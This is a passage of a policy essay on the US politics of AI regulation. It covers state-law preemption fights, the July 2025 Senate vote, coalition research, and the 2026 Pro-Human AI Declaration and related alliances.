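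The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards what safety advocates want. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November 2026 and then a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be one such third party. A teenager who confides in a chatbot is a user, so a case like Garcia's might not qualify. A rejected job applicant might count as a third party, but most specialised hiring tools would probably fall outside a bill about frontier models. Civil rights advocates have a separate bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2025 (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026).

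If one of these bills gets close to passing, the companies may ask for a cap on their liability. Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which also required power plants to buy insurance up to the cap. Weil rejects this as a model for frontier AI, because a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. An ethics group might reasonably accept a cap of $10 billion in return for quick payments and access to evidence, since hardly any discrimination case would come near it. A safety group would have reason to object, because the same cap would reduce the expected payment of the company with $50 billion from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion, while the expected harm is $10 billion.

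## The Senate vote of July 2025 and the arithmetic of combined support

None of the liability bills in Congress can easily become law on one party's votes. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 members to end debate, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. The need for votes from both parties is probably the most practical argument for a joint front. Civil rights groups, unions and consumer advocates have their best contacts among Democrats, while people who talk about national security, faith or family find it easier to reach Republicans. If each side brings senators whom the other could not persuade, together they can pass a bill that neither could pass alone.

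Two sets of groups can add their votes together only if they persuade different senators and none of those senators drop out when the groups combine. Suppose one set can persuade 48 senators and the other 14. If the two lists don't overlap, the bill has 62 votes. If eight of the 14 are already among the 48, it has 54. If there is no overlap but five senators drop out because they dislike their new allies, it has 57.

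The best-known evidence that a mixed coalition can win is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### A ban inside a budget bill

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's main tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 civil and human rights organisations, quoted the clause in a letter to senators. It said that no state "or political subdivision" could enforce a law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI. Cities are political subdivisions, so New York City probably could not have enforced its audit requirement for hiring tools. The clause would also have blocked enforcement of the laws on frontier developers that California and New York later adopted. It included no federal rules to replace the state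 and local ones.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so an ordinary bill would have needed at least seven Democrats. A budget bill can pass by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, but senators can object to parts of it that have little to do with spending or revenue. In June, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, described this as a way to skirt the Senate's rules and objected in its press release, *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version*, that billions of dollars for internet access now depended on the ban.

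### What the opponents feared

The first large protest came from the left. On 19 May more than 140 organisations, including tech workers' groups, teachers and artists, wrote to House leaders, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. The letter, which the National Consumer Law Center published as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), calls the clause "sweeping". The signatories mainly feared that nobody could hold companies to account. They wrote that a company might deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and still be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public", as The Hill's *A big beautiful AI rule ban* reported.

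In June more than 50 civil rights organisations, including the NAACP and Color Of Change, signed the Leadership Conference's letter, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). They warned that the moratorium would cut short states' debates about algorithms and other problems with AI. This is close to the ethics camp's usual concern.

Other opponents' reasons had little to do with either camp. The National Conference of State Legislatures objected to federal overreach and worried about children's privacy and investment in local infrastructure. Democratic staff quoted its statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. A sequel, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, quoted the conservative Heritage Foundation, which thought the moratorium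 threatened states' efforts "to curb Big Tech's worst abuses" and their power to protect children and working families.

WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reported that parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also appealed to lawmakers, as did many governors and state attorneys general. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* reported that large technology companies had pushed for the ban, while advocacy groups across the political spectrum opposed it.

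### A deal that lasted less than a day

Removing the ban took a simple majority, so the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus needed four Republicans. Exactly four had vocally opposed the ban from the start, according to *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, an advocate for children's online safety. If she had changed sides and nobody else had, the vote would have been 50 to 50, and the amendment to remove the ban would have failed.

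At the end of June, Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's chief advocate in the Senate, offered Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a ban of five years instead of ten. States would still have been able to regulate AI to protect children online and people's images and likenesses. The second exception would have covered the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law backed by Nashville's country music industry that stops AI tools from copying an artist's voice without consent, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The ban would still have been tied to broadband money.

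The compromise would have met the concerns of parents and musicians but given almost nothing to the ethics or safety camps. Neither exception would have covered a rejected job applicant or let a state demand safety plans from frontier developers. A broad opposition is vulnerable to such offers because its members want different things, and a sponsor needs to satisfy only enough of them to reach a majority.

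Blackburn accepted a compromise with Cruz on the ban on state AI regulation, then withdrew within 24 hours, citing "problems with the language". She joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in sponsoring the amendment that removed the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* celebrated the result. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the ban, so Cruz voted to remove it.

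So the margin of 98 votes is misleading as a measure of how many senators the campaign persuaded. Cruz, who had every reason to know the count, said his compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn not backed out. Once she did, his allies had little reason to vote for a ban that was about to lose. Perhaps 50 of the 99 votes are evidence of which senators the campaign persuaded, and the rest came from senators who preferred to be on the winning side.

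Cruz blamed the defeat on China, a teachers' union leader, "transgender groups" and Governor Gavin Newsom of California, among others. Newsom was an odd choice, since he had vetoed SB 1047, the safety camp's most ambitious state bill, in 2024. Blackburn's record on child safety and her state's music industry explain her position better than anything on Cruz's list. It isn't clear that an ethics–safety alliance won her vote, which was the one that mattered. The people a conservative senator from Tennessee answers to were better placed to win it.

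### How much of it was coordinated?

The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) credits "a massive coalition" of people from across the aisle and the country. The word "coalition" covers several kinds of cooperation.

The left had a real issue alliance. Demand Progress convened the May letter, organised another to the Senate in June, and helped produce a third in July. That letter, published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), told Trump that there was "no acceptable version" of a moratorium. The Leadership Conference led a separate letter, but the consumer group Public Citizen signed both it and the May letter, so the two networks at least overlapped.

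The public record suggests that left and right acted in parallel. The Heritage Foundation and the state legislatures' conference made their own statements, which Senate staff later compiled into lists under titles indicating that the reasons differed. The Consumer Federation describes a massive coalition, but its evidence is that its members "along with many others" called their senators, which people can do without speaking to each other. The two sides formally joined in the Senate, where Cantwell and Blackburn sponsored the same amendment.

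The safety camp's part is harder to trace. The Hill singled out two groups of tech workers and Public Citizen among the signers of the May letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, hosted a letter from state lawmakers opposing the ban on its website, so at least one group close to the safety camp was helping state officials. There may have been more coordination by phone or in private meetings than these documents show, but nothing in them suggests that the two camps shared a platform or strategy.

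The ban's opponents won the July 2025 vote with one organised alliance, many separate campaigns and a senator who changed her mind, which weakens the vote as an argument for a standing coalition. But a permanent convener did help when the ban came back.

### Preemption without a law

In November 2025 Republican leaders considered putting a similar ban into the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Demand Progress had a new letter ready with more than 250 signatures from parents' groups, unions, artists, environmentalists and educators (*250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). A week later Doris Matsui, a Democratic representative from California, reminded congressional leaders of the 99–1 vote (*Matsui letter opposing AI moratorium and proposed AI preemption executive order*, 2025). Congress again left the ban out.

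Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened states that have "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. According to the article, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has argued at each step that neither the president nor an agency can override state law.

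EPIC may well be right, but the pressure had an effect before any court ruled. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, the 2024 law against discrimination by automated decisions. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. According to EPIC, the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

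In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and companies with popular chatbots to publish plans to protect children. The bill combined a safety demand with a family demand, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House stopped it with a 12 February letter telling the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Republican voters don't seem to have minded Fiefia's position. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, although the contest was not only about AI.

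These episodes show a limit of the 2025 victory. Opponents can defeat a clause in Congress by removing it once, but lawsuits and threats to funding can wear down states one at a time. A national letter with 250 signatures does little to help a governor facing a federal lawsuit.

### From blocking a law to passing one

Groups can oppose a bill together more easily than they can write one. In 2025 a civil rights group and the Heritage Foundation could both get everything they wanted from a single deletion. To pass a law, they would have to accept the same text, including clauses that one of them dislikes.

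The party balance has also changed. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January, the Senate will stand as follows, counting independents who vote with the Democrats as Democrats.

| Task | Votes needed | A possible majority |
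|---|---|---|
| Remove the ban from the budget bill, July 2025 | 51 | 47 Democrats and 4 Republicans |
| Pass an ordinary bill from January 2027 | 60 | 56 Democrats and 4 Republicans |
| Override a presidential veto from January 2027 | 67 | 56 Democrats and 11 Republicans |
| Block an ordinary bill from January 2027 | 41 | Democrats alone |

Four Republicans would again be enough if every Democrat agreed and Trump signed the bill. If he vetoed it, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In that case, an ally with Republican friends would be most useful, and the numerical argument for a coalition is strongest.

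In June 2026, after the executive order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a broad federal law, the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze.

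Many of the 2025 opponents were again on the same side in opposition, but their counterproposals differed. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia said that states should keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, wants any broad federal reform to centre on AI's effects on workers. Both positions are compatible with audits of frontier developers, but audits are not the top priority in either.

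In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only frontier developers, using the same computing threshold as the state laws. It would stop states from imposing new duties on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, make rules for deployers and protect minors.

This bargain would affect the two camps unequally. A civil rights group would keep the state laws it cares about most, because those bind employers and other deployers. A safety group would give up the chance of stronger state audits like Illinois's in return for federal rules that might be weaker. If the bill had moved quickly in that form, each camp would have had a different reason to accept or refuse it, and an alliance between them would have faced the sort of offer that Cruz made to Blackburn.

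Trahan has since proposed to turn the clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal act would survive and weaker ones would give way. That would suit both camps better, although somebody would still have to decide which laws count as more protective. Alan Butler of EPIC favours building on the strongest state rules in this way. But Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, so the bill may lose its Republican author if it adopts the version that advocates prefer. Industry doesn't gain much from it either. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at the same debate that what matters is "a harmonized national approach", and a floor would still let rules differ between states.

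His association estimates that preempting state AI laws with a single rulebook would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. In the same analysis, the association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, so companies operating nationwide have some reason to object to state-by-state regulation.

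The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November, is a more hopeful sign for the argument from numbers. Two Democrats and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, lead the caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. Its name and its planned role in responding to AI failures are closer to the safety camp's interests than to the ethics camp's.

### When varied coalitions succeed

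Political scientists have studied whether unlikely allies win more often. In *Strange Bedfellows*, Phinney (2017) examined how advocates for poor Americans worked before the welfare reform of 1996. She argues that groups with little money make up for it by lobbying alongside very different partners, who bring skills and contacts the groups lack. A legislator also learns more from hearing the same request from a charity and a business than from two charities. And because such alliances are hard to hold together, legislators can infer that the members care. The advocates gained influence, but the law still ended the federal guarantee of cash help for poor families.

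Geoff Lorenz tested the idea on more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. He compared the groups supporting and opposing each bill, and looked at whether a committee took the bill up, the stage at which most bills die. He explains in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that a supporting coalition did better if its members came from many industries and causes. Large coalitions did worse than small ones, other things being equal, and donations made almost no difference.

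The effect is modest. Lorenz counted how many more industries and causes a bill had among its supporters than among its opponents. Moving from well below average to well above average on this measure, a difference of about 18 industries or causes, raised the chance of committee action by about nine percentage points. Adding about 43 organisations without adding variety lowered the chance by about eleven points.

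His estimates imply that one more supporter from a new sector raises the odds of committee action by roughly 2%, while one more from a sector already represented lowers them by about 1%. On this evidence, a safety group would add a little to a bill backed only by civil rights groups, about as much as a sheriffs' association or a network of churches would. The research supports recruiting from a variety of sectors, but it gives no special reason to pair ethics and safety advocates.

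Lorenz found that variety mattered more under divided government, because committee chairs then have a greater need for signs that a bill can survive. Government will be divided from January. He also notes that existing law is easier to defend in such periods, which fits the record on preemption.

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) compared 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. On issues that many groups were lobbying about, more diverse coalitions got what they wanted significantly more often. On issues that drew little lobbying, they did worse than uniform ones. Junk suggests that when many groups are lobbying, policymakers worry more about breadth of support, and members of a mixed coalition have more reason to overcome their differences. Many groups lobbied about the proposed ban on all state AI laws. Fewer usually lobby about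 a technical standard for evaluating models, so a small group of like-minded experts might do better there.

The evidence is slightly different for rules that government agencies write. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, used plagiarism software to find phrases that final rules shared with coalitions' comments, covering nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies borrowed more from coalitions that combined different types of organisation, such as unions and advocacy groups, but coalitions of Democratic and Republican groups had no such advantage.

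Dwidar suggests that organisations of different types give officials better information by pooling their knowledge (Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*). Officials also don't need 60 votes, which may be why they care less about bipartisanship. Coalitions of all kinds had more influence on rules that drew little attention. This finding concerns coalitions in general, not whether variety helps them more on quiet issues, so it doesn't contradict Junk. Borrowed wording is an imperfect measure of influence, since an agency might have planned the same phrase anyway. In related work on groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor, Dwidar found that joining a coalition did not bring influence by itself, but a varied membership and money did.

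*Power to the Partners* (Dwidar 2025) reviews older studies of coalitions and finds mixed results. Several found no benefit from coalitions, or even a disadvantage. Groups may be more likely to form a coalition when they expect to lose, which would make coalitions look less effective than they are. Coalitions could also look more effective than they are, if bills that are already doing well attract a wider range of supporters.

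There is less evidence on whether alliances should last, but it is more relevant here. Staff of the California legislature list the groups for and against each bill, and their lists cover more than 33,000 bills from 1997 to 2018. Bills with more supporters, or more varied ones, passed more often. Going from supporters of a single type to an almost even mixture raised the odds of passage by about 20–25%, which would turn a 67% chance into roughly 71%. But coalitions that were both very large and very varied gained less than the two effects combined would suggest, especially if they included groups representing racial minorities. This shortfall largely disappeared when the same organisations had often been on the same side before.

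This is the best support in the research for a standing coalition over a one-off letter. It may be partly circular, since groups that often agree are likely to work on the kinds of bills that pass. The ethics and safety camps have little shared history of this sort and could build it only by working together on smaller bills first.

Working coalitions are also much smaller than the lists of signatories on the 2025 letters. *Interest Group Coalitions in the States* (Newmark and Nownes, 2025), a survey of more than 2,000 lobbyists in all 50 states, found that coalitions usually have ten members or fewer and that most groups belonged to both short-term and long-term coalitions. A letter with 250 signatures shows support, but a handful of organisations must still negotiate the text of a law.

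Groups can also work together in Congress without backing the same candidates. Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez found that interest groups divide into two party camps when they endorse and fund candidates, but their alliances over bills are much more mixed (The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009)). So the safety donors and progressives who opposed each other in the 2026 primaries could still support the same audit law.

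### What voters want and what changes their votes

Public support for regulation is broad, and neither camp created most of it. For example, the Democrats who won in Texas and Ohio by opposing data centres took up an issue that local residents, environmental groups and unions had championed.

Legislators respond less to broad agreement than to a smaller number of people who will change their vote over an issue. Suppose that 80 of 100 voters in a district favour audits of AI companies, but only one of them would switch candidates over audits. Forty oppose a planned data centre, and six of those would switch. A candidate in a close race has more reason to talk about the data centre, although twice as many voters favour audits.

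Most polls on AI regulation measure whether voters favor it. The press release for the 250-group letter, for example, says that an overwhelming majority of voters want accountability and government oversight for AI companies. Such findings help a legislator who already wants to act, but one who doesn't can safely ignore them if nobody will punish inaction.

The NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite comes closer to the second kind. More than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, a remarkable figure for an issue that hardly registered in 2024. We can't tell from this how many people voted differently because of the issue, since a loyal Democrat or Republican can say that it weighed heavily and still vote as usual. The question also combines AI and data centres, so the results don't separate worries about electricity bills from worries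 about discrimination or loss of control.

A legislator could therefore satisfy many of these voters by restricting data centres while doing nothing for either camp. Congress can't determine from the poll what to pass, and the victors haven't agreed on how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the panel because they want to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

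## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the alliances of 2026

Left and right defeated the ban on state AI laws in July 2025 mostly by working separately. Six months later the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, brought together about 90 political, religious and community leaders from both sides at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. Church leaders sat next to trade unionists, and progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president sat near Trump's supporters in the media. This account of the meeting comes from the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which reprints the start of a report in The Verge.

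### Writing the declaration

The organisers deliberately excluded the AI industry. Major technology executives had attended the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, said that corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions. Ethics advocates had long complained that safety organisations were too close to the companies, so excluding the industry removed one of their objections, whether or not the organisers had them in mind.

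Members of the group drafted the text at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The institute published it on 4 March 2026 as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It has 33 principles under five themes, although AFP reported 34 in a story that TAG24 published as *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

| Theme | Principles | Some of the most specific demands |
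|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No bailouts for AI companies and no exemption from oversight |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of chatbots before release for effects such as suicidal thoughts; labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work |
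| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; a right to delete one's personal data from training sets |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children |

Legislators could turn some of these principles into law fairly easily. Others, such as the principle that AI must not curtail individual liberty, are so broad that they could justify almost any law or none.

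According to AIChief's summary of The Verge's report, even the least popular principle had the approval of 94% of the people at the meeting, so only about five of the 90 did not support it. Such broad agreement is impressive, but it limits what a text can contain. Stricter enforcement of civil rights law against employers, for example, would probably have had much less support in a room with so many conservatives, even if half the participants thought it vital.

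None of the principles mentions discrimination, but they would still help Derek Mobley, the job applicant who sued Workday. The ban on using AI as a "liability shield" would prevent employers and vendors from avoiding legal responsibility through their software. It also addresses the DAIR researchers' objection to the pause letter, that talk of machine minds shifts blame from companies to their products. Mobley could see and correct the data that employers and vendors held about him. If an AI system did harm, it should be possible to find out why and who was responsible, but the declaration doesn't say that a biased decision counts as a harm.

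### Who signed and who did not

By May 2026 the list had 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations, though it repeats some names. The website invites "prominent individuals", but a school bus driver and a seventh-grader signed too. The better-known supporters fall roughly into these groups:

| Constituency | Examples |
|---|---|
| Trade unions | American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute |
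| Religious groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association |
| Conservatives | Institute for Family Studies, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck |
| Progressives and consumer advocates | Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen, Ralph Nader |
| Parents and mental health campaigners | Parents RISE!, the head of a suicide prevention charity |
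| AI safety | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, staff of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI |
| Critics of technology companies | Meredith Whittaker of Signal, TechEquity, Tech Justice Law, the Center for AI and Digital Policy |

Companies were excluded from the discussions, but some of their people are on the list. One of the four names at the top is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later took charge of AI at Microsoft.

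Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute and had called existential risk a ghost story, so few people in 2023 would have predicted that she would sign a text prohibiting superintelligence for now. Her signature doesn't necessarily mean she changed her mind, because someone who thinks the companies are selling a fantasy can still want to stop them racing towards it.

AI Now itself did not sign, and neither did DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League, the American Civil Liberties Union or the NAACP. The broadest alliance on AI so far therefore lacks the best-known organisations in AI ethics. None of the five seems to have publicly explained why it didn't sign. Some may have objected to the text or the other signatories, and others may never have considered signing, so their absence doesn't prove a boycott.

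The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American federation of unions, did explain its reservations. It supported the "spirit" of the principles but attached its own statement, which warned of discriminatory outcomes and called for stronger bargaining rights and protection of copyright and workers' civil rights. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. Some of the missing groups might have signed a declaration that included those clauses.

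Catherine Bracy, who heads TechEquity, argues in *The Critics are Right* that terms like "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" don't resonate emotionally with most people, which may explain why such clauses are hard to sell. She thinks the left needs its analysis of corporate power to win, but wants it to connect that analysis with what these tools mean for human experience.

The signatories also present the same text very differently. In Hardin's press release, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant families. Ekō, a progressive campaign group, blames billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman in its petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and complains about spying and rising healthcare bills. Stix and Maas recommended this kind of agreement, and it has the weakness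 they warned about: allies who never discuss their reasons may not know where they will disagree. The founders of a group called Humans First discovered their disagreements within weeks.

### Humans First loses its left wing

Humans First, which began as a project of the Center for AI Safety, launched in late February 2026 with organisers from the left and the right. One founder, Joe Allen, was a former correspondent on Bannon's *War Room* podcast and had also been in New Orleans. In March the group held a town hall in a Manhattan church, where, according to Spitfire News, three organisers with left-wing backgrounds spoke while Allen sat in the back corner. The group wanted politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic.

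A month later Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer says the joint group was a great idea in theory, but left and right use different language and work in completely different ways. Park and Tegmark's model assumes that groups keep all their strength when they merge, but Humans First lost one of its two halves.

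In May, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president for an executive order that would make companies safety-test their most powerful models before release. The letter compares AI with nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already controls, and lists threats to cybersecurity, infrastructure, finance, elections, biosecurity and the military. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names two signatories from the safety camp, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Dozens of pastors and local activists also signed.

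Kremer told the Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping people kill themselves. Those stories may have persuaded many of the pastors too, but the letter's demand was about frontier models and catastrophe. The letter had little visible effect on the White House, which at the end of September still preferred a "morally binding" pledge by the companies.

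Humans First grew out of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, so some Trump allies called it "astroturf", a campaign in which rich donors hide behind ordinary citizens. Kremer replied that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who financed Open Philanthropy, had not given the centre money for several years, and that Humans First was already independent when she joined.

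### A coalition with a chief executive

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is closer to a standing coalition than the declaration is, with a chief executive, a steering committee and more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Besides coordinating policy, it plans to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", work with countries other than the United States and China, test campaign messages, and encourage demand for better products.

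The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, the Montreal research institute Mila, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact, and Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt founded. The unions and churches that broadened the declaration's support are not on the committee. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which in 2023 asked regulators to stop new GPT releases, is a member of the coalition, but AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League are not.

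The Future of Life Institute also organised a "Pro-Human Assembly" for 15 September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed the speakers the day before. Sanders and Bannon were to speak alongside Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just quit Anthropic. The other speakers included Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind had defeated the ban on state laws; Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; and several union leaders. None of the speakers Curi names came from an AI ethics group or a civil rights organisation.

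Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death, was also due to speak. She told Curi that parents like her would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good Kids Online Safety Act. Her remark suggests that members of a broad alliance may each suspect the others of being willing to trade their cause away.

Curi thought it "far from settled" whether such alliances would lead to policy. By early December Congress had not passed a law on frontier models or AI liability. A letter was the clearest statement of what a mixed group of advocates wanted from Congress.

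### The minimum

On 16 September, the day after the assembly, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter. It cites that summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers, and makes three demands:

1. The government, not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
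2. Independent evaluators should examine advanced models and their development, and audits should be mandatory.
3. Federal law should be a floor, so that states can still adopt stronger rules.

The letter calls these safeguards the "minimum threshold" for a federal framework. It describes other measures, "from whistleblower protections to additional child chatbot safety requirements", as deserving Congress's attention but not part of that minimum, and it does not mention discrimination.

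Senators can infer from the word "minimum" what they can leave out. A bill with binding standards, independent audits and a floor for state laws would meet the letter's threshold even if it had nothing on children or hiring, and its sponsors could quote the signatories in its favour. A bill with excellent rules on chatbots for children but only voluntary standards for frontier models would fall short, and its opponents could quote the signatories against it.

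About a third of the organisations, including the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, Encode AI and FAR.AI, come from the safety camp, and all five individuals are associated with it or its causes. The other organisations include consumer groups (Consumer Reports, Public Citizen), democracy campaigners (Common Cause, Issue One) and the Institute for Family Studies. Consumer Reports and Common Cause endorsed the claim that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". That is a considerable success for safety advocates, who spent years trying to persuade people outside their circle to take the idea seriously.

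Common Sense Media and Design It For Us, which campaign for children's safety online, made the most visible concession. They may have had good reason to, since child protection is popular with both parties and has its own bills, so their demands don't depend on a frontier law. The letter is also explicitly about "frontier AI risks". The minimum also leaves out whistleblower protection, which safety advocates badly want.

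The third demand would also help the ethics camp. A broad federal law without a floor could override Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment along with the state's audits of frontier developers. But the floor would protect only laws that states have already passed or may pass later, so it would not help a job applicant in a state without a ban like Illinois's.

Many people join these alliances because of child safety, and extinction is usually near the bottom of the public's worries. The text that the professional advocates negotiated reversed that order. This isn't very surprising, since the organisations with the most expertise on frontier models had the most to say about a letter on frontier models. But anyone who joins such an alliance for another cause should find out early whether the alliance's minimum demands will include it.

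### Would extinction get lost in the crowd?

Some safety advocates fear that a popular movement would soon stop working on the risk its founders cared about, as Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. Useful safety policies change as the technology does, but popular movements don't easily change their demands. If a movement had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, its central demand would now be unworkable.

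Supporters also have no way to measure whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying. Leicht therefore expects more tangible causes to take over until the movement becomes an "everything bagel of populist commitments". He says the concerns that could end up steering it include bias, discrimination, the environment and equality, which cover much of the ethics camp's work.

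Leicht also feared for the safety camp's reputation. He thinks senators struck down the ban on state laws because the public opposition looked genuine, and that opposition organised with safety donors' money would impress them less. He had predicted attacks like those on Humans First as astroturf. He worried about extremists too. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack.

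*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a simpler point about credibility. If someone warns that an asteroid is about to hit the Earth but also campaigns about zoning rules, listeners will wonder how real the threat is. This is a fair criticism of safety advocates who also campaign on housing, but it is weaker against an alliance on AI. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might sensibly join forces with someone who is suing an AI company over something else.

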